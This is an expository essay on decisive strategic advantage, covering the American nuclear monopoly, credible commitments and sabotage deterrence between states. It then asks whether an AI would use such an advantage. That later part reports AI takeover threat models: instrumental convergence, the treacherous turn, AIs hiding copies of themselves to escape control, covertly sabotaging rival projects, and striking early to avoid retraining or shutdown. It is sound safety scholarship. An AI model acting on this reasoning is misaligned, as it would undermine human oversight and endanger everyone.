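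Quester's explanation holds only if the United States could have won the war and kept what it had won, which is doubtful for most of its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 it could have destroyed nine cities at most. The Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion and the loss of more than 20 million people, so it would probably not have surrendered. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in any war. In the earlier schema's terms, the chance of success was low, the harm to America's allies would have been great, and nobody knew how long control would last. The United States therefore probably did not have a DSA between 1945 and 1949.

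The United States' position improved after its nuclear monopoly ended. By June 1950 it had nearly three hundred bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. By 1952 the American arsenal had grown to 841 bombs. *A "Wasting Asset"?*, an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, is about American strategy between 1949 and 1954. Its title refers to an asset that its owner must use soon or lose. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in those years, even though it was fighting in Korea for much of that time.

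Those later years are better evidence of restraint than the years of the monopoly, because by then the United States could have done far more harm than it would have suffered. But they may not be evidence about a DSA either, because destroying the Soviet Union's cities would not have given the United States the means to govern the Soviet Union, let alone the rest of the world.

If the United States had a DSA at some point during its nuclear monopoly, then at least one democratic government declined to use one for several years, even though it expected to lose it. If it never had one, the monopoly is not evidence of how a holder would behave, but it does show that a state can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon and still be unable to take over the world. Either way, the evidence concerns one country with one political system, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done if he had been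 the only leader with the bomb for four years.

### Why people hold back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly and gives several reasons why people might not use a DSA. He wants to know whether an AI would have the same reasons, but they also help in judging how far to trust a human who has a DSA.

The first reason is risk aversion. Bostrom's example is a state that will not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of making it ten times as large. This gamble breaks even on average, so a state that refuses it must value the territory it has more than an equal amount of extra territory. Risk aversion is more likely to restrain a holder with a doubtful advantage than one that is nearly certain to win, because the second faces little risk.

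Some people also stop looking for something better once they have enough, or behave as they think someone in their position should. Others follow rules that forbid an act however good its consequences. The American ideal of never striking first is such a rule, and it would not weaken as the gains from striking grew. But people can reinterpret a rule. Gentile describes preventive war as striking an enemy that *appeared* to threaten the country with an air attack, which allowed its advocates to think of the enemy's preparations as the first blow. A leader who wanted to use a DSA could probably find a threat that made the attack seem defensive.

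A third reason is that the members of a group may not trust one another. Dialogue Review asks what would stop a movement with the support of 60 per cent of the population from splitting once it had deprived the other 40 per cent of power. Just over half of the movement, about 31 per cent of the population, could exclude the other 29 per cent. About 16 per cent could then exclude the next 15, and so on, until a handful of people ruled. Anyone unsure of ending up in that handful has a reason not to join the movement. This is a serious obstacle for plotters, but much less so for an established government, whose members already have laws and institutions to protect them from one another, so it probably had little to do with American restraint in the 1940s.

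The last reason is that bombing twenty Soviet cities would have killed an enormous number of people, and the American public might not have supported it. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical country that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. If the Americans held back out of horror at mass killing, that reason would not apply to such a country.

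States do act preventively when few people would be killed. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, though it did not go ahead. Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, later sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. These cases suggest that a democracy might well use a DSA to halt rival AI projects if it could do so with few deaths, even if Quester is right that it would not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

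### What rivals would have to believe

A state that has decided never to use a DSA may still end up at war, because other states may not believe it. Patell and Guest use the term *trampling* for using a DSA to threaten another country's survival. If China or Russia expected the United States to trample them, they might attack before it was strong enough to do so.

Such an attack could be limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might go after data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not risk a full nuclear war in response. They think that a state racing to superintelligence could avoid this danger in only three ways:

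- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the state would have no need to hurry.
- It might hide its progress. But a rival could follow its use of electricity, its purchases of equipment and the movements of its researchers.
- Its rivals might think that they could win the race themselves. But then the race would be very close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

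Preventing espionage could make war more likely, because rivals that can steal the leader's work can keep up and have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader.

The historical record is more reassuring than the game. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, and neither superpower attacked China before its first test in 1964, although each was about to gain a weapon that could destroy cities. But the superpowers could still defend themselves or retaliate after a rival got the bomb. States could do neither against a rival with a DSA, so they would have a stronger reason to act before a rival gained one. Researchers disagree about how likely they would be to do so. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the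 range, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues, whose 2025 article examines how AI might cause a great war, at the low end.

To reassure its rivals, a state has to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others believe it will keep. Patell and Guest give two reasons this is especially hard with a DSA. The *power shift problem* is that the promise has to hold after the state has become much stronger. Other countries can learn little about what it would do then from its good behaviour while they can still punish it. The *type shift problem* is that the state's intentions may change too. An election might bring in a more aggressive leader, or the same leader might become more ambitious once domination was within reach.

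### Promises that cost too little to break

A state can make a promise credible by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. Political scientists call this *tying hands*. A president might promise publicly never to trample another country, so that voters and foreign governments could hold the president to it.

Suppose that an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling its rivals and would lose 10 in reputation for breaking its promise. Keeping the promise leaves it where it was, at 0. Breaking it is worth

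100 − 10 = 90

so the government will make the promise, wait until it has a DSA, and break it. A penalty of 50 would not be enough either, since it would leave a gain of 50. In the model that Patell and Guest use, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain. Once it reaches 100, the rival no longer needs to know whether it faces an aggressive government or a peaceful one, because neither would benefit from breaking its word.

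The loss of reputation is unlikely to be a penalty of that size. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments normally punish a state by refusing to deal with it in future, but a state that rules the world doesn't depend on their cooperation. Patell and Guest think there would be some penalty. A government might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, and if AI made the country rich anyway, conquest would add less. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

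A state might instead try to prove its good intentions by spending a large sum in advance. This is a *sunk cost*, which the state pays whether or not it later keeps its promise. Suppose that either kind of government would lose 20 from a preventive war, and that paying the sum would persuade the rival not to start one. A peaceful government would pay up to 20, because it gains only by avoiding the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it also gets the chance to gain 100 by trampling. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a peaceful one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

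Economic growth makes both kinds of cost harder to set. If a state agrees to a penalty worth a tenth of its national income and AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the penalty falls to a hundredth of its income. Meanwhile, the value of ruling the world has probably risen.

Institutions can help a little by making it harder for one person to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's power over the decision to go to war, and choosing officials with a record of caring about the sovereignty of other states. Any new law would need careful wording. For example, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might fall outside that definition, because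 it might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

Even a penalty of the right size might not solve the type shift problem, since a future government may want domination more than the present one does. Suppose that trampling would cost the rival 100, and that a preventive war would cost it 20. It does better to hold back only if the chance of trampling is at most

20 / 100 = 20%

If each of the next three American elections had a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would ignore the promise, the chance of at least one such government would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The rival would attack even if it was sure the current president was sincere.

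This model assumes that a preventive attack always works. If it worked only half the time, the rival would suffer the losses of a war and might still be trampled, so it would attack only once the chance of trampling reached 40 per cent. A state can therefore make an attack less likely by protecting or dispersing its data centres, but its rivals may see this as preparation to dominate them.

### Why uncertainty helps

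So far I have treated the leader's DSA as certain. In practice, a rival would have three separate doubts, which Patell and Guest list. A DSA might not be technically possible, the United States might not be on course to get one, and it might not want to use it for trampling. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a DSA is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States will get one if it is, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States will then trample it. The chance that all three happen is

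0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. In the example above, the rival attacks only if the chance is more than 20 per cent, so it would hold back without any reassurance. If it were certain that the United States was about to get a DSA, the first two numbers would both be 1, the chance of trampling would be 30 per cent, and it would attack. Its opinion of American intentions is the same in both cases.

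Suppose the rival is more afraid of domination, or less afraid of war, and will attack if the chance of trampling is above 3 per cent. While the rival still has the first two doubts, the United States can prevent an attack by reducing the last number from 0.3 to 0.25, because 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 is exactly 3 per cent. A few credible gestures might be enough. If the rival had neither doubt, the United States would have to reduce the same number from 0.3 to 0.03, which would mean persuading a frightened rival that it was almost certainly safe.

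Imperfect promises are therefore most useful while people still disagree about whether a DSA is possible. If AI progress removes the first two doubts, the danger can rise from 3.6 to 30 per cent even if American intentions stay the same. The United States would then need much stronger commitments, and might have little time to arrange them.

Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest point out that new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest to other countries that such weapons are on the way. For example, a measure might lower the expected chance of trampling from 30 to 20 per cent but convince the rival that the United States is 70 per cent likely to get a DSA if one is possible. With a 30 per cent chance that a DSA is possible, the overall danger, as the rival sees it, rises to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 4.2 per cent. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk,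 because such rules would be only weak evidence of a DSA rather than a new but less powerful weapon. That seems right for a general law about war powers, but less so for rules that mention a particular technology.

### Giving up the ability

If no practical penalty is large enough, a state could try to make trampling impossible for itself. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for a DSA, or systems that have these abilities but would refuse to use them, for example to design a superweapon, even if the president asked. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not have to fear being trampled, whatever the next government wanted.

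Nobody knows how to build such a system. Users can still get AI systems to do things that developers have tried to rule out. The rival would also need to know that the systems it could inspect had these limits and that no other systems were hidden elsewhere. Hidden systems would be particularly hard to rule out. A system that never designed a weapon might still make discoveries in physics or biology that people could turn into weapons without its help. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, each one would have to refuse to build another that lacked the guarantee. This would make the guarantee very hard for anyone to remove, including a developer who discovered that the system had the wrong goals.

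Limits on particular weapons would be simpler. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to identify an attack correctly even though both its owner and the enemy had reasons to feed it false information. A missile that disables itself on entering a certain country's airspace would only have to detect its own location. But neither would reassure a rival unless weapons with such limits made up most of the US arsenal and the rival could check that the United States was not building others without them.

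Another proposal is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Losing them would be a much larger penalty than a loss of reputation, and the penalty would not depend on voters being angry. It could also grow over time if the United States kept sending a fixed share of its chips abroad. But an aggressive government might seize the chips at the moment it attacked, or build enough at home to do without them.

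Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. The country would be giving up part of its sovereignty to prevent a war that most of its leaders do not expect.

### Sabotage and abstention

Rivals could also try to stop anyone from getting a DSA. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil the AI's training, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists, because data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building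 one deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. A state that thinks its future depends on an AI project may treat an attack on the project as an attack on the country. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has gone off. No equally clear sign shows when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for world domination, and under MAIM the most nervous rival decides when that has happened. If five states each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a project intolerable and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

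Covert sabotage also fails to deter a state that doesn't know it has been attacked. Hendrycks and his co-authors count it as an advantage that a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, because training an AI is unpredictable. But a state that expects attacks may also blame a rival for a genuine fault. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. These measures would help, but each requires some of the trust that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. In a later article that Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and a co-author write that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article never discusses whether a state could earn that trust by demonstrating restraint.

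Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. They think that states are wrong to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They describe it as a *trust dilemma*, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. These are the values that they give to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
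|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State builds | 2 | 1 |

Building alone is worth only 2 because it could lead to war, loss of control of the AI or the end of democracy at home. If the state thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). It should therefore hold back if

10*q* > 1 + *q*

which is true whenever *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

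The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If building alone were worth 12, because the state was sure that it could control the AI and keep its advantage, no amount of confidence in its rival would be enough to make it hold back, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement is therefore least likely to hold for the states most optimistic about superintelligence, which are also the most likely to build it.

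Hendrycks and his co-authors raise the main objection, which is that a state can't be sure its rivals have really stopped. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was doing so in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites or to do it with far fewer chips. They hope that fear of war would be enough to keep states to the agreement, which makes their proposal more like MAIM than it first appears.

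They are also more pessimistic about promises than Patell and Guest, and hold that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when a state's survival is at stake. That is a strong argument against relying on reputation once a DSA is certain, but the example of the three doubts shows how a modest promise could still prevent a war before then. Sabotage and abstention have to succeed before anyone has a DSA. If a hidden project gets one first, its rivals can rely only on the restraint of whoever controls it.

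## Whether an AI would use such an advantage

If an AI had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and its makers had lost control of it, nobody could vote it out of office or shame it into keeping a treaty. Many people who study AI risk expect such a system to take over the world, even if nobody ever gave it an ambition to rule. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI has goals about how the world turns out.
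2. Control of the world would help it to achieve almost any such goal.
3. It lacks the restraints that hold people back.
4. An AI with a DSA would therefore use it.

Someone who thinks each of the three premises is 80 per cent likely to be true if the earlier ones are should put the chance that all three are true at about 51 per cent (0.8³).

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an early version of the argument in 2008. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reports Omohundro's view that all advanced AI systems were likely to show certain "basic drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have an urge to, and an AI might seek power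 for the same sort of reason. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats power itself as the means common to most goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reads Carlsmith as concluding that a superintelligent agent would by default disempower humanity.

### Whether the AI would have goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or of calculating the digits of pi for ever.

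A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom answers that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever else is needed to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning other things.

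The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and a highly intelligent machine with no goals may be possible too. Gallow asks why a system could not play chess, manage people's money and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as existing machines mostly do. Even if a system did have desires, training it for a task would be more likely to make it want to do that task than to make it want something else.

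The main reply is that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe artificial general intelligence as able to pursue high-level goals by carrying out complex plans over long periods, and they think every leading AI company is working towards this. A system that runs a year-long project, notices obstacles and finds ways round them behaves as if it wanted the project to succeed, whether or not it feels anything. Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions (as reported by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne).

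An AI can have goals that taking over the world would not serve. An AI that only wants to finish its current translation gains nothing from being in power ten years later, whereas one that wants to maximize a company's profits for decades might gain a great deal. Customers will pay for AI that can run a business for years, which gives developers a reason to build systems that plan far ahead. But a system could make long-term plans because its instructions call for them, while caring only about doing each day's work well. It is therefore plausible that the systems companies hope to build would have goals that taking over would serve, but this does not follow from their intelligence alone.

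### Whether ruling the world would serve most goals

Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to try to survive, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. He calls this overlap in intermediate goals *instrumental convergence*. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more with more computers, and would have to stop if somebody switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to take resources from people and to remove anyone who might stop it.

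Gallow objects that this confuses what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to improve its own mind or stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

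The objection has less force against an AI that already has a DSA. Such an AI is like a person who could become a billionaire by signing a form. Gallow replies to a similar point that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the AI's desires. An AI devoted to calculating pi might not want to interrupt its calculations at all. But if it cared about future digits nearly as much as present ones, a week spent taking over the world's computers would soon gain it more digits than it lost.

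Gallow also tests the claim mathematically, starting from complete ignorance about what the AI wants. Every possible future gets a random score for how much the AI would like it. The scores are the same on average for every future, and learning one reveals nothing about the rest. The AI then chooses the act with the highest expected score. If it has only two options, such as taking over and not taking over, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

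An even chance of a takeover would be alarming, but a real AI would have many options. If it has *n* of them, Gallow proves that each has at least this chance of being the best:

1 / 2^(*n* − 1)

That is 25 per cent for three options and about 0.2 per cent for ten. But an AI could also take over in many different ways, so the chance that its favourite option is a takeover depends on how finely one divides the options. The formula therefore does not give a probability of takeover.

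When there are more than two options, some are more likely than others to score highest. An act with only one possible outcome gets the score of a single future, which may be very high or very low. An act that might lead to any of ten futures gets the average of ten scores, which will usually be middling and so is less likely to be the highest. So if the scores follow a bell curve, the AI will tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that the AI will tend to preserve its own desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later, but finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

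A takeover would give the AI more choices later, but a war would leave much more to chance than carrying on as before. Gallow concludes that tendencies to favor having more choices later and leaving less to chance support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

The assumption that the scores are independent matters a great deal. If an AI likes a future with a million paperclips, it will probably also like one with a million and one. Factories and electricity are most useful for goals with this kind of pattern, and Gallow's random scores leave the pattern out. But people who claim to know nothing about the AI's goals have no reason to assume the pattern. To defend the premise, they need evidence about the goals that training tends to produce.

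Other philosophers have criticised particular steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. On one of them, an act promotes a goal by making it more probable, so whether it does depends on what the act is compared with. An AI that wanted more paperclips would be more likely to get them by conquering the world than by doing nothing, but perhaps no more likely than by persuading investors to build a paperclip factory.

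Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must try to keep its goals. Bostrom's reason for this claim was that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later. They reply that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because after the change the goal is no longer its own. Gallow, however, agrees with Bostrom on this point. If Southan and colleagues are correct, a perfectly rational AI could let its developers retrain it, which removes one motive for a takeover. It would still have a reason to seek resources for whatever it wanted at the time.

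**Goals that are easy to satisfy.** Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources. Likewise, an AI that cared only about one small region of space might still collect resources from the rest of the universe to build defences around that region. This would take almost no effort once it had probes that could copy themselves.

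Bostrom's examples explain why an AI that already ruled the world might never stop expanding, but they give an AI much less reason to risk a takeover in the first place. Suppose an AI is 99.9 per cent sure of getting its paperclips peacefully and would be completely sure if it ruled the world, but people would scrap both the AI and the paperclips if it tried to take over and failed. If a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one 0, holding back is worth 99.9. By the earlier decision rule, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent, so it might have no reason to try even with a DSA.

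Modest goals make an AI cautious only if failing would endanger them. If people would scrap the AI but probably leave its paperclips alone, failing might be worth 99.8, and the required chance of success falls to (99.9 − 99.8) / (100 − 99.8), or 50 per cent.

An AI might also want power but want other things more. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to a state that seeks power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people. This is a good reply to the claim that a powerful AI would kill everyone, but a weaker one to the claim that it would take over, because an AI that cared a little about people could let them live and still deny them any say in the future.

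### Whether the restraints would be missing

People with power over others may hold back because they fear losing, have enough already, follow rules, distrust their accomplices or recoil from killing. An AI might have none of these reasons. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the human sense of honour as an accident of evolution, a "weird hack" that was useful most of the time. It adds that AI training stumbles on different solutions from those of evolution, so even an AI with some attachment to keeping promises would not be attached to it in the same way we are.

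This is a good reason not to expect human scruples to appear by themselves. But developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train for honesty and restraint. They also train language models on human writing, which contains much moral instruction but also many admiring accounts of conquerors. Bostrom suggests that one way to predict a machine's goals is from the human it was copied from. He had in mind a detailed computer copy of a brain, and he warned that its values could easily become corrupted during the copying or afterwards.

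Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a more specific proposal, called *law-following AI*. As Salib and Goldstein describe it, developers would train AI systems to be intrinsically motivated to obey the law. Such a system would not stage a coup, but it might lawfully gain enough wealth and influence to have the law changed to suit it.

Developers would also have to distinguish a system with real scruples from one that behaved well only because doing so served its goals. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate pi and, for the moment, can do so best by promoting human welfare. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Until then, it would act just like an AI that valued people for their own sake. Developers can test how a system behaves when it is weak or in a simulation, but nobody can safely give it a DSA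 to see what it does.

Risk aversion might be easier to specify than morality. Suppose that an AI can have 1 per cent of the world's resources if it behaves well, and would have nothing after a failed takeover. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the 1 per cent is worth 1 and the whole world is worth 100, so it should attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 1 per cent. If extra resources quickly become less valuable to it, the 1 per cent might be worth 90, and it would need a chance above 90 per cent. Training that produced the second attitude could prevent many reckless attempts. But an AI with a DSA might have a 99 per cent chance of success, which would make a takeover worth attempting under either attitude.

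Distrust of accomplices is the restraint on seizing power that an AI is most likely to lack. A human dictator has to worry about ambitious generals, but an AI might not if it filled every post with copies of itself that shared its goals.

### Attempts before a decisive advantage

In the usual story, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it has a DSA. This is called the *treacherous turn*. Sotala doubts that an AI would always wait that long. He calls the level of ability at which an AI stops cooperating its *threshold for non-cooperation*, and thinks it could be anywhere from very low to very high, depending on the AI's goals, resources and rivals.

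The decision rule shows how rivals can lower the threshold. Take the earlier example, in which winning is worth 100, failing 0 and holding back 60, so that an attempt needs a chance of success above 60 per cent. Now suppose that the actor is an AI, and that it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that another AI will take over if it waits, leaving it with nothing. Holding back is then worth

(1/3 × 60) + (2/3 × 0) = 20

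and the required chance falls from 60 to 20 per cent. An AI with a 30 per cent chance would have waited before but should now strike, although it has become no stronger and its goals are the same.

Rivals can have this effect without being close to a DSA. The online essay *Defect or Cooperate* considers ten AIs that would each get a tenth of the universe's usable matter if all of them cooperated. It concludes that one of them should cooperate only if the chance that no other AI takes over is at least ten times its own chance of taking over. Suppose each has a 7 per cent chance if it tries, which makes the threshold 70 per cent. If the other nine hold back, the chance that no other AI takes over is 100 per cent, so the tenth should hold back too. If the other nine all try, their chances add up to 63 per cent, because only one AI can end up ruling the world. That leaves a 37 per cent chance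 that none of them succeeds, so the tenth should also try.

The ten AIs could therefore live in peace or all attack at once, depending on what each expects the others to do. If they all attack, there is a 30 per cent chance that every attempt fails. The essay acknowledges that this calculation is pessimistic, because it assumes that no two AIs could both benefit from sharing any of the matter.

Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many developers build AI systems that are misaligned but not very capable. Each system reasons that some other prototype may be more capable, and that its own small chance of success will only shrink. The systems turn on humanity one after another and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. They have a major strategic advantage (MSA) but not a decisive one (DSA).

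Some early attempts might aim at less than taking over the world. An AI might try only to escape its owner's control and get into a position to resist more powerful AIs later. People could easily misjudge such an attempt, since an AI would start by acquiring computers and hiding copies of itself whether it was defending itself against other AIs or preparing to take over the world.

The opposite case is an AI that waits for people to give it an advantage. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google takes strategic advice from an AI that remains officially confined. The advice is good, so the company grows more powerful and takes increasingly questionable actions that nobody can stop. Meanwhile, the AI writes code that people find hard to understand and that quietly sabotages other AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power, with the AI effectively in charge. Such an AI has a high threshold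 for non-cooperation because it gains so much by cooperating.

Even an AI with no rivals may have little to gain by waiting if it expects its owner to retrain it or switch it off next month. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company will want to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent if it can get one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

### Giving an AI a reason to hold back

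Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose to raise that value by giving AI systems certain legal rights. They model the present situation as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own affairs. The game has the same payoffs for both sides:

| | Other side attacks | Other side ignores it |
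|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side gets 1,000 more by attacking if the other side attacks, and 2,000 more if it does not. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch the AI off would probably fail as a remedy. The promise would make the AI better off only by making people worse off, so people would be tempted to break it, and the AI would know this. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be no better, because a side destroyed in a breach could not sue.

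They recommend instead that AI systems have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. An attack would end all future exchanges, so the more trade both sides expected, the more they would lose by fighting.

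Suppose trade raises the value of peace for each side from 3,000 to 10,000, an invented figure. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, so neither side wants to attack if it trusts the other. If an AI thinks people will stay peaceful with probability *q*, peace is worth 10,000*q* to it, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Peace is the better choice if *q* is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Some trust is still necessary, and Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would help create it by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

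Trade could continue even if AI became better than people at every kind of work. For example, an AI might be able to spend an hour either repairing a server or doing research worth $1,000 to it. A person needs ten hours for the same repair and charges $200. The AI gains $800 by hiring the person and doing the research. If its research becomes worth $10,000 an hour, it gains $9,800. The gains disappear if keeping the person alive uses up something, such as electricity, that the AI needs more than the person's work, or if people can no longer do any work that would save the AI valuable time.

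For these reasons, Salib and Goldstein think that only an extremely powerful AI would have nothing to gain from peace. It would have to be able to win at almost no risk and almost no cost, before people could destroy the things it wanted. But an AI with a DSA might come close to this, and the terms of any bargain would get worse for people as it did. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent of the resources to each side, and any division that gives each more than that would be better for both. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, it should accept nothing below

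0.95 × 80% = 76%

and people could hope for at most 24 per cent. If it is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it will accept nothing less than everything.

Trade also gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but not necessarily a reason to leave them free. European empires ruled people whose labour they wanted. An AI with a DSA might be able to force people to repair its servers for less than it would have to pay willing workers, unless forced labour was so much less productive that paying was cheaper. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this option because every attack in it is an attempt to win everything, and the fighting destroys much of the value of trade.

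An AI could also use its rights to grow stronger. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computers, weapons and political influence, and attack once it no longer needed the bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen but argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI of moderate power without rights would almost certainly attack at once. Their argument depends on their model of the present situation. If training had made such an AI unlikely to attack even without rights, giving it property might create a new danger.

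Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to limit this danger. The law could forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight, to buy weapons or to invest in political influence, and could require it to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would have to reflect how much closer a violation had brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. They would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

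People could also make winning less attractive to an AI. One suggestion is a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. If, for example, holding back is worth 60 to the AI and failing is worth 0, lowering the value of winning from 100 to 70 raises the chance of success it needs to justify trying from 60 to about 86 per cent. Such a system would help only if the AI couldn't disable it first, and an AI that could might already have a DSA.

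Bostrom mentions that an AI might make its promises credible by adopting a final goal of keeping them and letting others verify that it has this goal. Otherwise, partners who couldn't trust it would refuse to deal with it. The AI would then have a reason to keep its word even after it stopped needing the bargain. But people would need a reliable way to inspect its goals, which they could also use to check whether the AI was aligned in the first place.

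Deals look more promising while an AI is weak. Readers of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have discussed a proposal to make deals with early misaligned systems. One argument in the discussion is that two misaligned AIs would probably have different goals, if training picks goals more or less at random from the many compatible with good performance. An early system would then gain little from its successor's takeover and might accept a modest reward for helping to prevent it. One reader doubted that the goals would differ so much, worried that an early AI could exaggerate the threat from its successor to get a better deal, and thought it hard to decide when people should start taking a model's offers seriously.

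## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

Nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world, so the evidence about present systems comes from smaller-scale tests and unplanned incidents. Researchers ask models to break into simulated companies, or offer them a forbidden shortcut and count how often they take it. In 2026, several models also attacked real computers during tests, which gave researchers evidence they had not planned to collect.

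### "It could not" and "it would not"

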